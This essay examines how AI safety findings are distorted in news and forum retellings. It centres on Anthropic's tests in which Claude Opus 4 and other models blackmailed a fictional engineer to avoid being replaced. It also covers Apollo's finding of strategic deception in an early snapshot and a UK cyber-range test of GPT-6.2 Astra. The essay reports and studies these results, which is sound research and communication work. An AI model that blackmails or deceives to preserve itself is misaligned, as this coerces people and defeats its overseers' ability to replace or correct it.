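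Twelve headlines from the following days, in English, Chinese and Russian, mention none of the three conditions. All twelve mention a test or a "cyber range" (a simulated network to attack), which is the most important detail for a headline to keep. The articles' openings added little, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives all three conditions in its first paragraph. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, put "with safeguards off" under the headline and left the configuration mistake for later. The opening of Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), which came from the news agency AFP, mentions none of the three, and neither does Zorz's own opening.

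Readers who continued past the opening could learn much more from some reports than from others, as two Chinese examples show. 陈 (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”，英国提醒企业：赶紧查漏洞！*, quotes the institute and explains all three conditions in a section on why real attacks are harder. 凤凰网's *人类出题用了5个月，OpenAI前沿模型仅用5小时攻克英国最难网络安全测试* (2026) retells a story from the *Guardian* and mentions only the missing safeguards, about halfway down.

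The institute's own writing may help explain why that condition lasted longest. Both the introduction to its blog post and the abstract of the technical report, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), include the missing safeguards but neither of the other two conditions. That would fit the evidence from health news, where journalists almost never supplied a caveat that the press release lacked. A dozen reports of one test are too few to establish the same for AI news, especially as some copied from others.

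Half of the headlines give the test's time as five hours, including Shanklin's (2026) *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* and Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. That figure comes from the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Presenting the best run as the result is a change in generality, and Euronews' *Модели OpenAI за пять часов взломали самый сложный тест Института ИИ‑безопасности Британии* (2026) extends it by crediting the five hours to OpenAI's "models", in the plural, although GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) turns 12 attempts at one test into 12 tests, which makes the achievement sound much broader.

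The headline on 凤凰网 compares the five hours with the five months that people spent on the problem. Both numbers are correct, but as Thesis9 points out, the five months went into building the network. Nobody measured how long human attackers would need to break into it, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model is faster.

Journalists added some of the emotional wording. The News International's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026), mentions fears, and Kovacs's, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026), describes the test as if it had lost a contest. But "blew through", the most vivid phrase in Constantin's headline, came from a post on X by the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete.

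Someone who wanted to dismiss the result could also cite the same conditions, for instance by writing that an AI had "broken into an unguarded building with the door open". But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, also with its safeguards off, so the favourable conditions alone cannot explain why the newer models succeeded. Those models had to find a route that nobody had planted, and they built some of their own tools to do it. The institute described the result as a lower bound on the models' abilities. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that had reviewed the network's design, warned that some British companies' networks could be vulnerable and urged organisations to reassess their defences immediately.

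## A test case followed from start to finish: the Claude blackmail result

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages. A few paragraphs that drew wide attention described a test scenario in which the model often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to stop the engineer from replacing it. Anthropic followed up with a study of 16 models in June 2025 and an explanation of the behaviour in May 2026. These documents and many of the news stories and forum threads about them are public, so anyone can compare the retellings with the originals. A single famous case can show how an AI result changes on its way to the public, but not how often that happens.

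### The system card of May 2025

Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to company emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before it starts work, Anthropic also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. When the emails described the replacement as more capable but with the same values, the model attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs. It did so more often when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. The system card gives no figure for that version, and its account of the test doesn't include the number of runs behind the 84 percent.

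Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of keeping itself in service, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, so Anthropic designed the scenario to rule these out. The next paragraph of the card gives this most important condition, saying that the model's "only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement". The 84 percent therefore doesn't show how often the model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use, where it could object or ask for a second opinion. But the model still had a harmless option in every run, which was to let the replacement go ahead.

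Anthropic concluded that the worrying behaviour it had found in the model was not a major new risk. The model acted to preserve itself only when a situation threatened it and encouraged it to think about its survival, and it reasoned openly when it did so. The tendency did not seem to affect its ordinary work.

A few pages later, the card describes separate tests by Apollo Research on an early snapshot, a version of the model saved before training finished. Apollo found more strategic deception in it than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised against releasing that version. Most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic thought the findings were largely due to the early version being too willing to follow harmful instructions, a fault Anthropic later reduced. It believed the finished model behaved about as well as other released models,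 but had no results from the same tests to confirm this.

### The 16 models of June 2025

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* used a more elaborate story. Each model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and learned that Kyle, an executive who was having an affair, was going to replace it later that day. In the version that produced the 96 percent figure, the system prompt also told the model to serve American interests, but the company was moving towards a global outlook that the replacement shared.

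Anthropic wrote the emails to make blackmail look like the only thing that would work. Kyle's colleagues had already failed to change his mind, the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and the people next in line for his job agreed with him. Only the story ruled out other options, since the software let the model send any email. In a demonstration, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, listed five options, including doing nothing and asking Kyle to talk, and rejected talking as unlikely to succeed in the minutes left.

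The table keeps the two documents apart. The averages are calculated from the rates that Anthropic published for each model.

| Version of the test | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 | Average of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card: replacement with the same values | 84% | not given | not given |
| June study: replacement with the same goals | 86% | 0% | 33% |
| June study: replacement and a conflict of goals | 96% | 80% | 62% |
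| June study: neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 86 percent rate is therefore a closer match to the system card's 84 percent than the 96 percent rate is. With 100 runs per model, chance could move such a rate by about seven percentage points either way, so the gap between 84 and 86 percent is not evidence of a real difference. The 96 percent rate also comes from runs that included a conflict of goals. Removing that conflict made little difference for Claude Opus 4, but GPT-4.1 never attempted blackmail without it.

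Anthropic itself has blurred the two set-ups. Its June post says the system card's experiment involved an executive and a shutdown planned for 5 p.m., but the card describes an engineer and gives no time of day. In 2026 the company summarized the June study as one in which models "blackmailed engineers".

The June post also begins with a chart of five models, all with blackmail rates between 79 and 96 percent. The full chart comes much further down and includes GPT-4o at 15 percent, Claude Haiku 3.5 at 10, Qwen3-235B at 9 and Llama 4 Maverick at zero. A reader who stopped at the first chart would think nearly every model resorted to blackmail nearly every time.

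Two further experiments make the result harder to dismiss. When Anthropic added an instruction not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96 percent to 37 percent, which is still high given that instruction. In the other experiment, the model first had to decide whether it was in a test or in real use. It stated that the situation was real in 21.4 percent of 500 runs, and it attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of those. When it stated that it was in a test, the rate was 6.5 percent. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along with what it recognised as a test, but it does not prove that idea wrong, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

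### How the press retold it

The most misleading headlines don't mention that the blackmail happened in a test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reads like a report of something that happened to a real person. Gwilliam's (2025) headline, *AI blackmails engineer & threatens to expose his affair*, does the same, and the article opens by suggesting that Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, "might be on the horizon". Nolan's (2025) headline, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, also doesn't say the scenario was fictional, but the summary directly below it mentions "a fictional test".

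The headline of BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* turns behaviour in one scenario into a general rule. The story corrects this by reporting that the model preferred ethical means when it had a wider range of possible actions. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) arguably undersold the finding, since any model that can write an email has the ability to blackmail, and the news was that this one did it without being asked. Axios did prevent another misunderstanding by explaining that Anthropic had released the model under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models largely because of the risk that it could help people make nuclear or biological weapons.

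PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* confuses the released model with the early snapshot. The rest of the headline presents Apollo's finding about strategic deception as if Apollo had tested the released model. The article does warn that the 84 percent figure needs context.

A subtler error began with TechCrunch, a technology news site whose report Slashdot's *Anthropic's New AI Model Turns To Blackmail* quotes at length. TechCrunch wrote that Claude Opus 4 tries more ethical means, such as emailing pleas, before it tries blackmail, and that Anthropic designed the scenario to make blackmail "the last resort". According to the system card, the model prefers such pleas when they are available, but they were not available in this scenario. Readers of TechCrunch's account would naturally picture a model that begged, failed and then turned to threats. TBS Graduates'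 *AI turns on villain mode*, which retold TechCrunch's story, repeated the last-resort claim, called the test an "incident" and called the fictional engineer the AI's "creator".

An accurate quotation can leave out just as much. Willison copied the card's description of the test word for word on his widely read site, but he stopped at the 84 percent figure. The card's next paragraph explains that the model had only two options, so his readers could not tell from the excerpt that Anthropic had ruled out any others.

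Coverage of the June study was also mixed. VentureBeat used the 96 percent maximum in its headline. LawAI, a law and AI institute, wrote that the models "almost always" settled on blackmail, which is true of Claude Opus 4 but not of the 16 models as a group, which averaged 62 percent. Fortune (2025) erred slightly in the other direction by describing the tests as a way to force particular actions out of the model. Anthropic had forced the model to choose between failure and harm, but had not forced it to choose harm. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, includes the forced choice and is still dramatic.

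### What forum users made of it

Few of the comments on Slashdot dealt with what the model had been told. Many were jokes about films. One user, imagining an AI connected to a nuclear launcher, concluded that Skynet was not a fantasy. Another thought that the model's apparent desire to stay in service came from "Anthropic's marketing team".

The thread also shows how a fair objection can become a false claim. One commenter correctly pointed out that Anthropic had designed the scenario to bring out blackmail by not letting anything else succeed. Somebody replied by asking whether it was "essentially a fake", and then accused the company of lying. Another comment in the thread asserts that the whole thing was "essentially faked" to make the model look more powerful. The Slashdot summary included the condition that so many headlines had dropped, and some readers concluded from it that there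 was no result at all.

Another commenter went to the system card itself and tried to make the blackmail result look trivial by quoting the sentence about prompts that tell the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". That sentence is about Apollo's tests, not the blackmail test. PC Gamer had used the same few pages of the card to make the finished model look worse.

Hacker News users did better at checking one another. In a thread preserved on the mirror site frontpage, one user doubted that TechCrunch had any evidence for the word "often" in its story and called the story marketing disguised as journalism. The person who posted the story replied with the 84 percent figure. Two others pasted the whole passage from the card, including the sentence about the model's only two options.

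Even so, they could not agree on what the passage meant. One user insisted that the model had been told to blackmail, and another flatly denied it. A third quoted the sentence about the two options and gave the thread's best summary, that nobody had explicitly told the model to do it but the set-up had guided it there. The user then added that the model "still could have pled", which contradicts the quoted sentence. In the June version, a model could at least have written a plea, though the story implied that it would fail.

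Smaller communities show the same range of reactions. In *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail* (stapp, 2025), a thread on a computer security forum, one member found the behaviour "all too human" and thought that AI was no longer just a set of algorithms. The next saw nothing mysterious in it, because the model would have been exposed to such reactions on the internet. In *Claude 4's Self-Preservation Tactics Explained in New Findings*, a thread on a forum for AI developers, someone who had first read about the test in *Business Insider* was surprised to find it in the system card and wondered whether Anthropic had added it after the story broke. The card was the source of the story, but a reader who gets the order wrong could easily mistake a voluntary disclosure for an admission made under pressure.

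### The explanation of May 2026

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a post for general readers, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the June test, meaning that none ever attempted blackmail in it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in a longer technical post with the same title, report that Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios that resembled the test, which is a reason to treat some of those scores with caution. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Those later models did not have that training, so their scores are better evidence of real improvement. Anthropic still does not consider its methods good enough to rule out Claude ever choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

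Companies train language models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, the company trains it to behave like a helpful assistant. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the original behaviour arose because training meant to produce good conduct had accidentally rewarded bad conduct, or because training for other skills had spilled over. They rejected both explanations in favour of gaps in safety training. Almost all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, so when Claude was working through a company's emails, it fell back on patterns from pre-training. In their account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave, based on expectations it had "most likely" picked up from science fiction.

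There is some evidence that science fiction about badly behaved AIs contributed to the blackmail result. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, perhaps because the name Claude triggered behavior learned in safety training. Further training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. In one experiment, combining such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. But good stories could improve a model even if bad ones hadn't caused the problem. The public post's explanation of the cause doesn't mention science fiction.

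Anthropic's announcement on X had a different emphasis. Daily AI Bites (2026) quotes the company as saying it believed "the original source" of the behaviour was online writing that portrays AI as evil and wanting to keep itself alive. The company added in the next sentence that post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. That second sentence is much less quotable, but it is closer to the technical post's main conclusion because it concerns what Anthropic's own training had failed to do.

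News reports repeated the first statement. The Next Web (2026) quoted it without the word "original", called it the simplest possible explanation on one reading, and wrote that Claude "did what the stories said it would do". A repost, Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), states in a subheading that the company "has traced" the behaviour to science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) was more careful in the body of the article, where it attributed the view to Anthropic and quoted "most likely", but it still described the behaviour as primarily the result of such text. Anthropic's own announcement had started this shift from an explanation about incomplete safety training to one about novelists and screenwriters.

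Hacker News users had guessed at much the same explanation a year earlier, in the thread about the system card. Several used it to dismiss the result as role-play. Others saw that the explanation doesn't make the behaviour safe. One wrote that if a company lets a model act on its real data and the model starts to play an evil AI, the consequences will be real as well.

### Whether the experiments were built to find danger

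In February 2026 Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, published the most developed version of a complaint that recurs in these threads. He was responding to a *Wall Street Journal* story about an AI agent that had "bullied" an engineer for rejecting its code. He did not mention the blackmail test, but his argument applies to it. He wrote that safety researchers design experiments to find evidence that machines act autonomously, and that nobody designs one to find the limits. He compared the researchers to doctoral students who must find a significant correlation or have wasted their time. He also argued that frightening results attract funding and front pages, while a finding that AI models are just software that people build and manage would attract neither. He added that the apparent autonomy disappears once people can see the exact instructions,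 which often give the machine conflicting objectives.

Much of this fits the June study. Anthropic states that it repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, so the 96 percent figure partly measures how well it searched for such prompts. A member of its alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in a remark that Willison reproduced, that the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. That would help explain why the story features an affair and a threat rather than something less dramatic. The remark gives critics good reason to ask why this result became so prominent, although a result that researchers chose for its effect can still be true.

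Other parts of the argument fit this study less well. Conflicting objectives cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 86 percent of runs when it had no assigned goal and the replacement shared its goals. Anthropic also looked, to some extent, for conditions in which models would not attempt blackmail. None did when there was neither a threat nor a conflict of goals, so this study had the control condition that Summerfield and colleagues found missing from much research on scheming. Anthropic tuned the prompts on its own models, but they also worked on most of the other models. Mueller's demand for transparency would have been fully justified in May 2025, when a Hacker News user looked for the prompts and found only the summary in the system card, but Anthropic published its code a month later.

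Anthropic defends the result as a stress test. The June post describes the aim as early warning, reports no known case of such behaviour in real use, and denies that the research suggests a preference for spontaneous blackmail. It also acknowledges that the prompts placed the important facts side by side, which may have led the model to use the affair simply because it was there. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about a newer set of simulations, advising caution about the rates because the researchers had deliberately searched for interesting failures.

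This is a good answer to the charge of bias if the claim is only that the behaviour can occur, because one reproducible case proves that, however hard the researchers had to look for it. It doesn't answer the charge if someone uses the 84 or 96 percent to show how dangerous Claude is in an office, and Mueller is right on that point. But he was too sceptical about the case that prompted his article. He asked whether the "bullying" had been a laboratory simulation and what connection the engineer had to Anthropic. Lynch and colleagues treat it as a real incident.

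### Which versions were wrong

The table sets the main versions side by side and marks where they changed the cause, certainty, generality or emotional weight of the original.

| Stage | What it claimed | Conditions it dropped | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, May 2025: system card | In a fictional test, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs | None | None |
| Headline, May 2025: The Decoder | Claude blackmailed an engineer | The test; the two options | Generality |
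| Forum comment, alarmed: Slashdot | Skynet was not a fantasy | Everything about the test | Certainty, generality, sensationalism |
| Forum comment, dismissive: Slashdot | The result was faked to sell the model | Accepting replacement was possible; nobody asked for blackmail | Cause, certainty |
| Announcement, June 2025: first chart in Anthropic's post | Five models blackmailed in 79% to 96% of runs | The models with low rates, shown further down | Generality |
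| Original, May 2026: Kutasov and colleagues | Gaps in safety training left Claude with habits "most likely" learned from science fiction | None | None |
| Announcement, May 2026: Anthropic on X | The original source was probably text about evil AI | The central role of the gaps | Cause |
| Headline, May 2026: Creative Collaboration | Claude learned blackmail from stories | "Most likely"; the gaps | Cause, certainty |

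The headlines about a blackmailed engineer were wrong, because no such person existed. PC Gamer's claim about the finished model and LawAI's "almost always" were also wrong. "Claude tried to blackmail an engineer in a test" would be loose but fair. It leaves out the two options, but a reader still learns that the situation was artificial and that the model did something its makers did not want. "Up to 96 percent" is also fair if the next sentence explains what the models faced. Ars Technica's headline is borderline, since Anthropic did point to such stories, though not as the main fault.

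Some dismissals were at least as inaccurate as the alarm. Nobody told Claude to blackmail anyone, and nothing in the documents suggests that Anthropic faked the result. The role-play explanation may well be right about the cause, but people distort the result when they use that explanation to argue that nothing happened. Critics have the facts right when they write that researchers left the model a choice between blackmail and being replaced, and that the result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

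## What happens when a claim is retold many times

Some of the errors in the blackmail coverage came from shortening and others from copying. Willison's excerpt stopped before the sentence about the model's two options, while TBS Graduates repeated TechCrunch's mistake about a "last resort". Shortening and copying usually occur together in real coverage, and it is hard to tell which earlier version a writer read. Experimenters can separate them because they decide what each person reads. Their chain experiments used medical papers and information about a chemical, food additives and nuclear power, so how far the results apply to AI safety is a matter of judgement.

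### Shortening a text and working from a copy

*Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of loss. The summary effect is the loss from making a text shorter, and the telephone effect, named after the party game, is the further loss from working from someone else's version instead of the original. The researchers paid online workers to shorten 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. In each chain, the first worker cut the abstract to about 1,000 characters, and later workers cut the previous summary to 500, 250, 125 and finally 64 characters, roughly the length of a headline. Each abstract went through eight chains. For comparison, other workers cut the original abstract straight to each length. Both kinds of summary lose information through shortening, so any difference between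 them comes from the telephone effect.

At the same length, chains of retellings gave a paper's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries did. The chains still preserved side details. At 64 characters, facts about who took part in the study made up 29 percent of the fully preserved facts in chains and 14 percent in direct summaries, while conclusions made up 4 percent in chains and 13 percent in direct summaries.

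In one of the studies, coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but the association reversed once the researchers accounted for factors such as smoking. In one chain of summaries, each shorter version left out more of this result, and the last one contradicted the paper.

A claim can lose an important detail in retelling even when nobody is careless. In a hypothetical warehouse test, a model alters an audit file in 12 of 100 staged runs. Suppose someone shortens this to "a model altered an audit file in 12 of 100 runs". The next person to shorten it cannot restore "staged" because they never saw it. Someone with the original could have dropped the number and kept "staged".

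Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also found that once a key phrase had survived several cuts, it became more likely to survive the next one, while facts became less likely to survive as the chain went on. A retelling of an AI result might therefore keep "blackmail" and "84 percent" but leave out the circumstances that explain them.

A good summary early in the chain helped. When a worker received the best of the eight summaries from the previous step, the new version kept most kinds of fact at least as well as a direct summary did. A plain 500-character text is probably easier to shorten than an abstract full of jargon. But even with the best intermediate summaries, the new versions were worse than direct summaries at keeping the conclusion and the basic description of what the study tested, which are the facts a reader needs most.

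Among summaries of similar accuracy, those that kept more of the abstract's key phrases also lost less meaning in the later steps, though not in the first ones. This does not show that quotation beats paraphrase. The experimenters did not assign workers to either style, and they disabled copying and pasting, which means few workers can have quoted at length. The result is still a reason for someone who reports a test scenario to keep the researchers' own word for it, such as "fictional" or "simulated".

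### Facts fade faster than tone

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes an experiment in which people passed on information by talking, with no length limit. The first person in each of 15 chains read six media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a widely used antibacterial chemical. That person discussed it with a second, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people.

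In one illustrative chain, the first person mentioned 30 facts. Thirteen reached the second person's conversation, and three, all distorted, reached the last. People along the way added seven new items, and two of the five items in the last conversation came from these additions and were unrelated to what the first person had said.

The chains also became less alike. On average, 53 percent of the items in one chain's first conversation were missing from another chain's first conversation, and by the tenth conversation, 87 percent were. One chain ended up discussing Greenpeace protests and another breastfeeding. Much of this divergence would happen even if people forgot items at random, because two short lists drawn from the same material overlap less than two long ones. Either way, someone who joins late will hear about a different triclosan problem depending on which chain they join.

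Moussaïd and colleagues measured the message signal, the share of evaluative statements that are negative, separately from the facts. It rose along the chains because reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones, though both became less common. On the curves fitted to the data, the tenth conversation had about 24 percent as many negative statements as the first and about 11 percent as many positive ones. At these rates, a message that began evenly balanced would be about 69 percent negative by the tenth conversation.

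The participants were already somewhat worried before the experiment, so the results don't show that retelling always makes a risk sound worse. On a scale from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous), they had rated the danger of chemicals in food and cosmetics at about 0.65 on average. More worried people tended to filter out reassurance and less worried people tended to filter out alarm, although the correlation was weak, at 0.25. A calmer group might have made the message more reassuring as they retold it.

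### How a group's starting view can outlast a balanced message

To study this, Moussaïd and colleagues built a simple model in which each person moves part of the way from their prior view towards the message they receive:

new belief = prior + s × (signal − prior)

Belief and signal both range from 0 to 1. The strength of influence, s, ranges from 0, where people ignore the message, to 1, where they adopt it completely. In the experiment, s was about 0.45.

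Suppose two online groups receive the same balanced message about a danger, with a signal of 0.5. In a worried group, where everyone starts at 0.8, the first reader moves to 0.8 + 0.45 × (0.5 − 0.8), which is 0.665. In a sceptical group, where everyone starts at 0.3, the first reader moves to 0.39, so the two readers are now closer together.

In the model, each person makes small edits to a message before passing it on. Someone with a belief of 0.7 adds an alarming statement with probability 0.7 and drops one with probability 0.3. For reassuring statements, the probabilities are reversed: 0.3 for adding and 0.7 for dropping. The paper's preprint prints this rule with its signs swapped, so that worried people would add reassurance. That version conflicts with the experiment, the simulation results and the published abstract, which describes participants changing messages to fit their preconceptions.

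The table follows both groups through five people, with the signs corrected. It starts from ten alarming and ten reassuring statements, as the paper's illustrations do, and uses average changes instead of random ones. The last two columns are based on a simpler assumption, which is not in the paper, that each person's message exactly matches their belief.

| Person | Worried, small edits | Sceptical, small edits | Worried, passes on own view | Sceptical, passes on own view |
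|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.390 | 0.665 | 0.390 |
| 2 | 0.672 | 0.385 | 0.739 | 0.341 |
| 3 | 0.680 | 0.380 | 0.773 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 0.374 | 0.788 | 0.308 |
| 5 | 0.697 | 0.369 | 0.794 | 0.304 |

Under either assumption, the balanced message influences the fifth person less than it influences the first. The message drifts slowly when the edits are small, but a short post would drift faster because one added or missing statement makes up more of it.

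The two assumptions produce different long-run results. If people pass on their own view, the groups return to 0.8 and 0.3 and stay there. If they make small edits to the message instead, the signal keeps moving towards 1 in the worried group and 0 in the sceptical one, and beliefs end up near 0.89 and 0.165, further apart than they began. This happens because a worried person in the model keeps adding alarm even when the message is already more alarming than their own view. The paper's warning that retelling can polarize people depends on the small-edits assumption. The simulation matched the range of views at the end of the real chains, but those chains mixed worried and unworried people, so the match doesn't test what happens among people who agree.

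The rule also leaves out the constant of −0.14 in the line fitted to the experiment's data, which means that people ended up less worried than the rule predicts. With the constant, the first worried reader would move to 0.525 and the first sceptic to 0.25. One possible reason for the lower worry is that participants had never heard of triclosan, so their "prior" was their opinion of chemicals in general. The exact numbers in the table matter much less than the point that the same fair report can become a warning on one forum and a reassurance on another without anyone lying.

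### Whether frightening subjects change more

Psychologists use the term "dread risk" for dangers that people see as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic. Loss of control over AI fits that description, while a chatbot's invented facts mostly do not. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) compared a subject that causes more dread, nuclear energy, with one that causes less, food additives. The first person in each of 14 eight-person chains read articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person, and so on down the chain.

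Messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall than those about food additives (74 percent of evaluative statements, compared with 65 percent). They also became significantly more negative along the chain, while those about food additives did not. Jagiello and Hills conclude that dread speeds up the change. But the change in negativity along the chain did not differ significantly between the two topics in a direct test, and people's sense of danger rose by about the same amount for both. The experiment is better evidence that frightening topics attract negative messages than that retelling makes those messages more negative at a faster rate.

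The experimenters also split every chain at the sixth position. In one branch, the sixth person read only the fifth person's message, and in the other they also read the original articles. Those who read the originals distorted 20 percent of statements, compared with 61 percent for those who did not. Their messages were not significantly less negative, but with only seven chains per topic, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

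In announcing the study, the University of Warwick (2018) claimed that the more people share information, the "more resilient it becomes to correction". This describes the tone fairly well but the facts poorly, since rereading the articles removed about two-thirds of the distortion. The university also presented the research as an explanation of why the world "looks increasingly threatening", which is a broad conclusion to draw from 154 people writing about two subjects.

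In other settings, reassurance spreads better than alarm. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, people in a network could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals when a simulated disaster might be coming. Safe signals spread faster, so false reassurances outpaced true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that when a disaster was on its way, false safe signals spread further than warnings in the first round, but warnings overtook them in later rounds. These results don't contradict the chain experiments, because the players passed on a simple signal rather than retelling an article from memory. They do suggest that people who have never experienced a danger may be too quick to pass on good news about it, which could apply to AI risk because no one has yet lived through an AI catastrophe.

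There is some evidence that the balance of risks and benefits in a message about AI affects how risky people think AI is. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, an experiment on AI health advice, found that people shown coverage stressing the risks rated the advice as riskier than people shown coverage stressing the benefits. The coverage accounted for about a fifth of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained, which is a large effect. Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording had little effect, so the choice of which risks and benefits to mention seems to matter more than the choice of verbs. However, neither study followed a message as it passed through several people.

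### When a language model writes the summary

Many people now ask a chatbot to summarise a paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: extending a finding from the people studied to people in general, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into advice. By the same standard, a summary that changed "the model altered the file in 12 of 100 runs" to "AI models alter files" would broaden the claim.

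The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained at least one broad conclusion. For the last column, the model's prompt included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | not applicable |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
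| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy causes it, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant find it harder not to, but they did not test this. They recommend Claude models because the models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5, and its difference from the originals only narrowly missed statistical significance, while ChatGPT-4.5's was significant.

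Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the chatbots with specialists who summarise medical papers for doctors. The specialists' summaries were about as restrained as the papers, while the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in the AI summaries than in the specialists'. As with the odds ratios for press releases, this doesn't mean that broad conclusions were five times as common. Specialists writing for doctors are also a more demanding comparison than a typical news story. Some changes the study counted are harmless. For example, changing "coffee did not have an effect" to "coffee does not have an effect" rarely misleads anyone. The researchers did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified.

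These models are far behind the ones people use at the end of 2026. Newer models are very good at finding numbers. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested how well models could extract measurements of calcium binding from published papers. The three leading models got the binding value right about 97 percent of the time, but they were less reliable at identifying the biological preparation and experimental conditions it belonged to. A model would make the equivalent mistake with the blackmail study if it reported the 96 percent figure correctly but attached it to the version without a conflict of goals.

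A more recent test suggests that greater ability alone does not stop language models from overstating. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers, hid those papers from the models' searches, and asked whether anyone had already studied the questions. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98 percent of the questions to be unstudied, but in its ordinary answers it said so plainly only 8 percent of the time. It usually acknowledged that the question was open but described related papers as having done most of the research. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones made better judgements but had a larger gap between those judgements and what they wrote.

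The models also overstated individual papers. They described a paper as nearly answering one of these questions 43 times, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. Building the answer from such separate checks raised Astra's rate of plain statements from 8 to 95 percent. Zyskind tested only questions that researchers ask, but someone who asks a chatbot whether research has shown that AI resists being switched off might run into the same problem. If so, asking separately exactly what the cited study tested would probably help more than adding "be accurate" to the first request.

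A chatbot has a big advantage over most human retellers because it can read a 319-page system card. A summary made directly from the card suffers only the summary effect, and it may well be better than a forum comment about a news story about an announcement. If the chatbot answers from the news stories its search returns, it loses this advantage and adds another retelling to the chain, and its confident prose gives readers little sign of the difference. *Not too long do read* (2025) also found problems with one-line AI summaries, which varied widely in length and could be harder to read than the abstracts.

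### When the original is one click away

People in the chain experiments mostly had a single source and no way to check it. Online, anyone can forward a post unchanged, paste a passage or link to the paper. Forwarding avoids errors from rewording, though a screenshot can still leave out the next paragraph. The sixth-position test by Jagiello and Hills, the closest of these experiments to following a link, suggests that links help correct the facts much more than the tone. The test probably overstates how much links help, because its participants were given the articles, while a forum reader has to decide to open a system card.

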